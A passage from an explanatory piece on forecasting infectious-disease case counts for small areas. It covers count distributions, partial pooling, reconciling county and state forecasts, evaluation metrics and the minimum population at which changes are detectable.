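Clean data can still be mostly zeros. Suppose a county reports 0, 3, 0 and 12 cases in four weeks, an average of 3.75. If a model forecasts 3.75 every week, its squared errors are 14, 0.6, 14 and 68, so 70% of the total comes from the last week. A network trained on squared error would mostly fit that one outbreak. Squared error is also the same for a miss of five cases whether the county expected 2 cases or 2,000, and training on it produces a single number for each forecast, without a range of likely outcomes.

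An alternative is to have the network forecast a probability for every possible count. The Poisson distribution is the simplest choice, but its variance always equals its mean, and in this county the variance is about 32. The negative binomial distribution allows for the extra variation:

$$P(Y=y) = \frac{\Gamma(y+k)}{\Gamma(k)\,y!}\left(\frac{k}{k+\mu}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{\mu}{k+\mu}\right)^{y} \qquad\qquad \text{Var}(Y) = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{k}$$

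$\mu$ is the mean and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter $k$ controls how clustered the cases are. A small $k$ means many quiet weeks and a few large outbreaks, while a very large $k$ gives a distribution close to the Poisson. With $\mu$ = 3.75 and $k$ = 0.5, the variance is 3.75 + 28.1, or about 32, which matches the data.

Some zeros may have another cause, for example that nobody sent a report that week. A zero-inflated distribution adds a probability $\pi$ of such a zero:

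$$P(Y=0) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,P_{NB}(0) \qquad\qquad P(Y=y) = (1-\pi)\,P_{NB}(y) \quad \text{for } y>0$$

where $P_{NB}$ is the negative binomial probability. To compare the distributions, multiply the probabilities they give to the four observed weeks. The result is the likelihood. The zero-inflated row uses $\pi$ = 0.4, $\mu$ = 6.25 and $k$ = 2, which keeps the overall average at 3.75.

| Distribution | P(0) | P(3) | P(12) | Likelihood of 0, 3, 0, 12 |
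|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.024 | 0.207 | 0.0004 | 0.00000004 |
| Negative binomial | 0.343 | 0.074 | 0.012 | 0.00011 |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 0.435 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.00019 |

These four weeks are about 2,500 times as likely under the negative binomial distribution as under the Poisson. The difference matters for planning, because the chance of a week with 12 or more cases is one in 1,900 under the Poisson and one in 12 under the negative binomial.

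Zero inflation improves the likelihood again, but by less than a factor of two. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, each extra parameter must raise the likelihood by a factor of at least 2.7, so four weeks of data are too few to justify the one added here. A forecaster could estimate $\pi$ from many counties together. If the file distinguishes missing reports from true zeros, using that information directly is better.

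An LSTM needs only a small change to work this way. Its final layer produces two numbers, $\mu$ and $k$, and training maximises the likelihood instead of minimising the squared error. If the network forecasts a rate per person and multiplies it by the population, the same weights can be used for large and small counties. The training data can include weeks with no cases, which Lucas and colleagues had to discard.

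The hospital-region study instead used quantile regression, which trains a model to forecast each quantile directly. For the 90% quantile, a forecast that is one case too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is one case too high. Adding up these penalties gives the weighted interval score, apart from a constant, so the model trains on the measure later used to evaluate it. Quantile regression doesn't assume any particular distribution, but its quantiles can come out in the wrong order and then need sorting. A count distribution is also useful for a county with many weeks without cases, because it gives the chance of at least one case. The argument for using a count distribution is based on the statistics of small numbers, and how much it would have improved the county LSTMs is unknown.

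### Borrowing from other areas

A county with few cases has too little data to estimate even its current rate reliably. Partial pooling combines the county's own rate with the average of a group, and relies more on the group when the county's figures are noisier. If $r_i$ is the rate observed in county $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the group average, the estimate is

$$\hat{r}_i = w_i r_i + (1-w_i)\,\bar{r} \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}$$

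where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates across counties and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance due to chance in county $i$.

A hypothetical state averages 20 weekly cases per 10,000 people. The true rates of its counties have a standard deviation of 5, so their variance $\tau^2$ is 25. Two of its counties both report 30 per 10,000.

| | Larger county | Smaller county |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100,000 | 2,000 |
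| Reported cases | 300 | 6 |
| Variance due to chance | 3 | 150 |
| Weight on the county's own rate | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Estimated rate per 10,000 | 28.9 | 21.4 |

The estimate for the larger county stays close to its own figure. The smaller county's estimate moves most of the way to the state average, because its six cases could easily have been four by chance.

A neural network can do something similar if training penalises large adjustments for individual counties, as in Google's hybrid model. A county can then get a large adjustment if it has plenty of data to support it, while one with little data stays near the common rule. Training one network per cluster of counties, as Wang and colleagues did, is a cruder way to use data from similar places.

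The six cases might be the start of a real outbreak, which partial pooling would then underestimate. If the smaller county reports the same rate for three weeks, the chance variance of its average falls to 50 and its own weight rises to a third, but the estimate still reaches only 23.3. The group also has to be suitable, because pulling remote farming counties towards the average of a state's cities could make their forecasts worse.

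### Making the forecasts add up

A state's case count is the sum of its counties' counts, plus any cases not assigned to a county. Forecasts made separately for the state and its counties rarely add up this way. Suppose a state has two counties, with forecasts of 40 and 60 cases, and a separate model forecasts 120 for the state. A hospital planner in one county and a state official would then be working from contradictory forecasts.

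The simplest solution is to add up the county forecasts and discard the state's. Another is to keep the state's forecast and scale up the counties in proportion. A third method adjusts all three numbers, moving the least reliable ones furthest. It chooses the values $a$, $b$ and $s$ that minimise

$$\frac{(a-40)^2}{v_a} + \frac{(b-60)^2}{v_b} + \frac{(s-120)^2}{v_s} \qquad \text{subject to } a+b=s$$

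where each $v$ is the error variance of a forecast, estimated from its past errors. The solution divides the gap of 20 cases in proportion to the variances. If they are 100, 400 and 500, the first county rises by 2, the second rises by 8 and the state falls by 10.

| Method | County A | County B | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Adding up the counties | 40 | 60 | 100 |
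| Scaling to the state | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Weighting by variance | 42 | 68 | 110 |

If the county errors are independent, their sum has a variance of 100 + 400 = 500, the same as the state forecast. The two estimates of the total, 100 and 120, are therefore equally reliable, and the best combined estimate is their average, 110. This halves the variance of the state forecast to 250. The counties' variances fall by less, from 100 to 90 and from 400 to 240.

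This calculation assumes that the three errors are unrelated, but during an epidemic, a model that misses a turning point is likely to be wrong in both counties at once. A fuller version of the method uses the correlations between errors, but 3,100 counties form almost five million pairs, and forecasters have only a few dozen weeks of data from which to estimate the correlations. They usually have to simplify, for example by reconciling one state at a time.

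Ranges need more care because quantiles don't add up. If the errors in the two counties are independent, with standard deviations of 10 and 20, the total has a standard deviation of about 22, not 30, because both counties are unlikely to reach the top of their ranges in the same week. Forecasters can solve this by simulating many possible futures for all the counties together and adding up the cases in each future. The hub's format didn't allow this, since teams submitted separate quantiles for each place. Lopez and colleagues list consistency between areas of different sizes among the improvements future forecasts need.

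DEFSI penalised its network during training when the county forecasts failed to match the state's. The penalty makes agreement more likely but does not guarantee it.

### Testing forecasts for small areas

MAPE is a poor measure for small areas. In the county with 0, 3, 0 and 12 cases, it can't be calculated for the two weeks with no cases. If those weeks are left out, a model that forecasts 50 cases in each of them isn't penalised. MAPE also favours forecasts that are too low, because their error can't exceed 100%, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. On the two remaining weeks, the constant forecast with the lowest MAPE is 3, although the average is 7.5.

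The weighted interval score works when counts are zero, but large counties dominate its average. Dividing it by the persistence baseline's score makes the results easier to compare, though this has to be done separately for places of different sizes.

| | Model's score | Baseline's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large county | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Small county | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Average of both | 41.5 | 51 | 0.81 |

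The combined ratio looks excellent even though the model is 50% worse than the baseline in the small county. Calculating a ratio for every county would reveal this, but a county with no cases for months can have a baseline score of zero, which makes the division fail again. A practical compromise is to group counties with similar populations and average the scores within each group before dividing. Lopez and colleagues used five groups with equal numbers of counties. Results for each group should also include coverage, because a model's ranges can be wide enough for cities but too narrow for small towns.

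The baseline itself needs sensible ranges. Ray and colleagues report that the hub took all the past weekly changes in a place, paired each with its opposite, and added each value to the latest count. In the example county, the changes are +3, −3 and +12, so the full set is −12, −3, −3, 3, 3 and 12. The forecast for next week is 12 cases, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 23. For later weeks, the hub repeated the step, which widened the range, and it replaced any negative values with zero.

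Forecasters divide the data according to where they plan to use the model. They withhold later weeks to test forecasts for counties in the training data, or withhold counties to test forecasts for new places, as Jafari and colleagues did with whole regions. But if the withheld counties were in the same wave as the training counties, the network has in effect already been trained on that wave. A stricter test withholds all the counties of several states and scores only weeks after the training period ends. It should also cover more than one wave.

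Bracher and Funk recommend testing in real time wherever possible. Nobody can use a correction that hasn't happened yet.

### The smallest area worth forecasting

Better methods can't remove random variation from small counts. The hospital-region study also tried to predict hotspots, which it defined as places where cases rise by at least 25% in a week. It excluded places that had averaged fewer than 30 cases over the previous seven days. In a place with a steady average of 30 cases a week, chance alone would produce a rise that large about one week in five.

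A rough calculation shows how many cases are needed for a real change to stand out. Suppose the weekly average goes from $\mu$ to $g\mu$. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the difference between the two weeks has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\mu + g\mu}$. Requiring the change to be at least twice as large gives

$$(g-1)\mu > 2\sqrt{(1+g)\mu} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu > \frac{4(1+g)}{(g-1)^2}$$

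The next table converts these thresholds into populations, using the US case rates of June and December 2020.

| Change in one week | Cases per week needed | Population needed, June 2020 | Population needed, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 12 | 20,000 | 2,800 |
| 50% rise | 40 | 68,000 | 9,200 |
| 25% rise | 144 | 243,000 | 33,000 |

The median US county, with about 26,000 people, was therefore just large enough to show a doubling in June and a 50% rise in December. These figures are minimums, because real cases come in clusters and because detecting a change that has already happened is easier than forecasting one. The smallest useful area depends on how common the disease is and on how large a change would affect a decision.

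The hub's weaker results in small places are consistent with this limit but don't establish where it lies. Lopez and colleagues also cite other forecasting systems that did better at smaller scales, probably because a county's own past is a better guide to its future than the state's past. Both effects can occur, because combining areas reduces noise but can also hide local changes. If one county goes from 40 cases to 60 while its neighbour goes from 60 to 40, their total stays at 100.

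Hospital regions are a reasonable compromise. They vary less in size than counties do, and the smallest has about 125,000 people. Insurance claims, symptom surveys and Google searches improved forecasts for these regions but were less clearly useful for whole states. The researchers suggest that such data help most where case counts are noisy.

For smaller places, forecasters can predict the chance that cases will exceed a threshold instead of predicting an exact count. A town with three cases a week doesn't need to know whether next week's count will be three or four, but it may need to know the chance of more than ten. A forecast that gives a probability for each possible count can provide this. Forecasters can also publish separate county forecasts during a large wave and combine neighbouring counties when cases are rare.

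### Places with little data

Many places have no movement data, and some report only once a week, but a useful system can still be fairly simple. Norlund and colleagues found that about 30% of the 363 studies they reviewed used a single type of data, most of the others combined only two, and research was concentrated in high-income regions.

The autoregressive model for hospital regions is a good starting point. For each horizon and quantile $\tau$, it forecasts the case rate $Y$ in region $\ell$ from three past values, a week apart:

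$$\text{Quantile}_\tau(Y_{\ell,t+a}) = \alpha + \beta_0 Y_{\ell,t} + \beta_1 Y_{\ell,t-7} + \beta_2 Y_{\ell,t-14}$$

where $a$ is the number of days ahead and each $Y$ is a seven-day average. The coefficients are the same in every region. The researchers refitted them for each forecast date on the latest 21 days, which gave 21 × 306 = 6,426 examples for four coefficients. This model needs no information on travel, weather or population, yet it was competitive with many of the hub's leading case models. Even with the extra data, the best versions improved on the persistence baseline by only about 20%, and by about 10% three weeks ahead. A place without such data is therefore missing a modest improvement, not the main part of the forecast.

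With weekly reports, the same model can use the last three weekly counts. It would have about a seventh as many training examples as it would with daily averages, but would lose less information than that suggests, because the averages for consecutive days overlap so much. When the local history is short, forecasters can also try a pretrained model and test it against the simple model before they rely on it.

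Forecasters without travel data can use distance and population instead. In a gravity model, the influence of a neighbouring place grows with its population and falls with the square of its distance. A town of 50,000 people 10 km away has a weight of 50,000/10² = 500, and a city of 500,000 people 50 km away has a weight of 500,000/50² = 200. The forecaster can use these weights to average the neighbours' case rates and add the result as one more input. This method requires only a map and a census, but it misses unusual connections, such as a mine whose workers fly in from another region.

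Places without an archive of past data can start one now. Kamarthi and colleagues found that the gains from their revision model levelled off after just six weeks of recorded changes.
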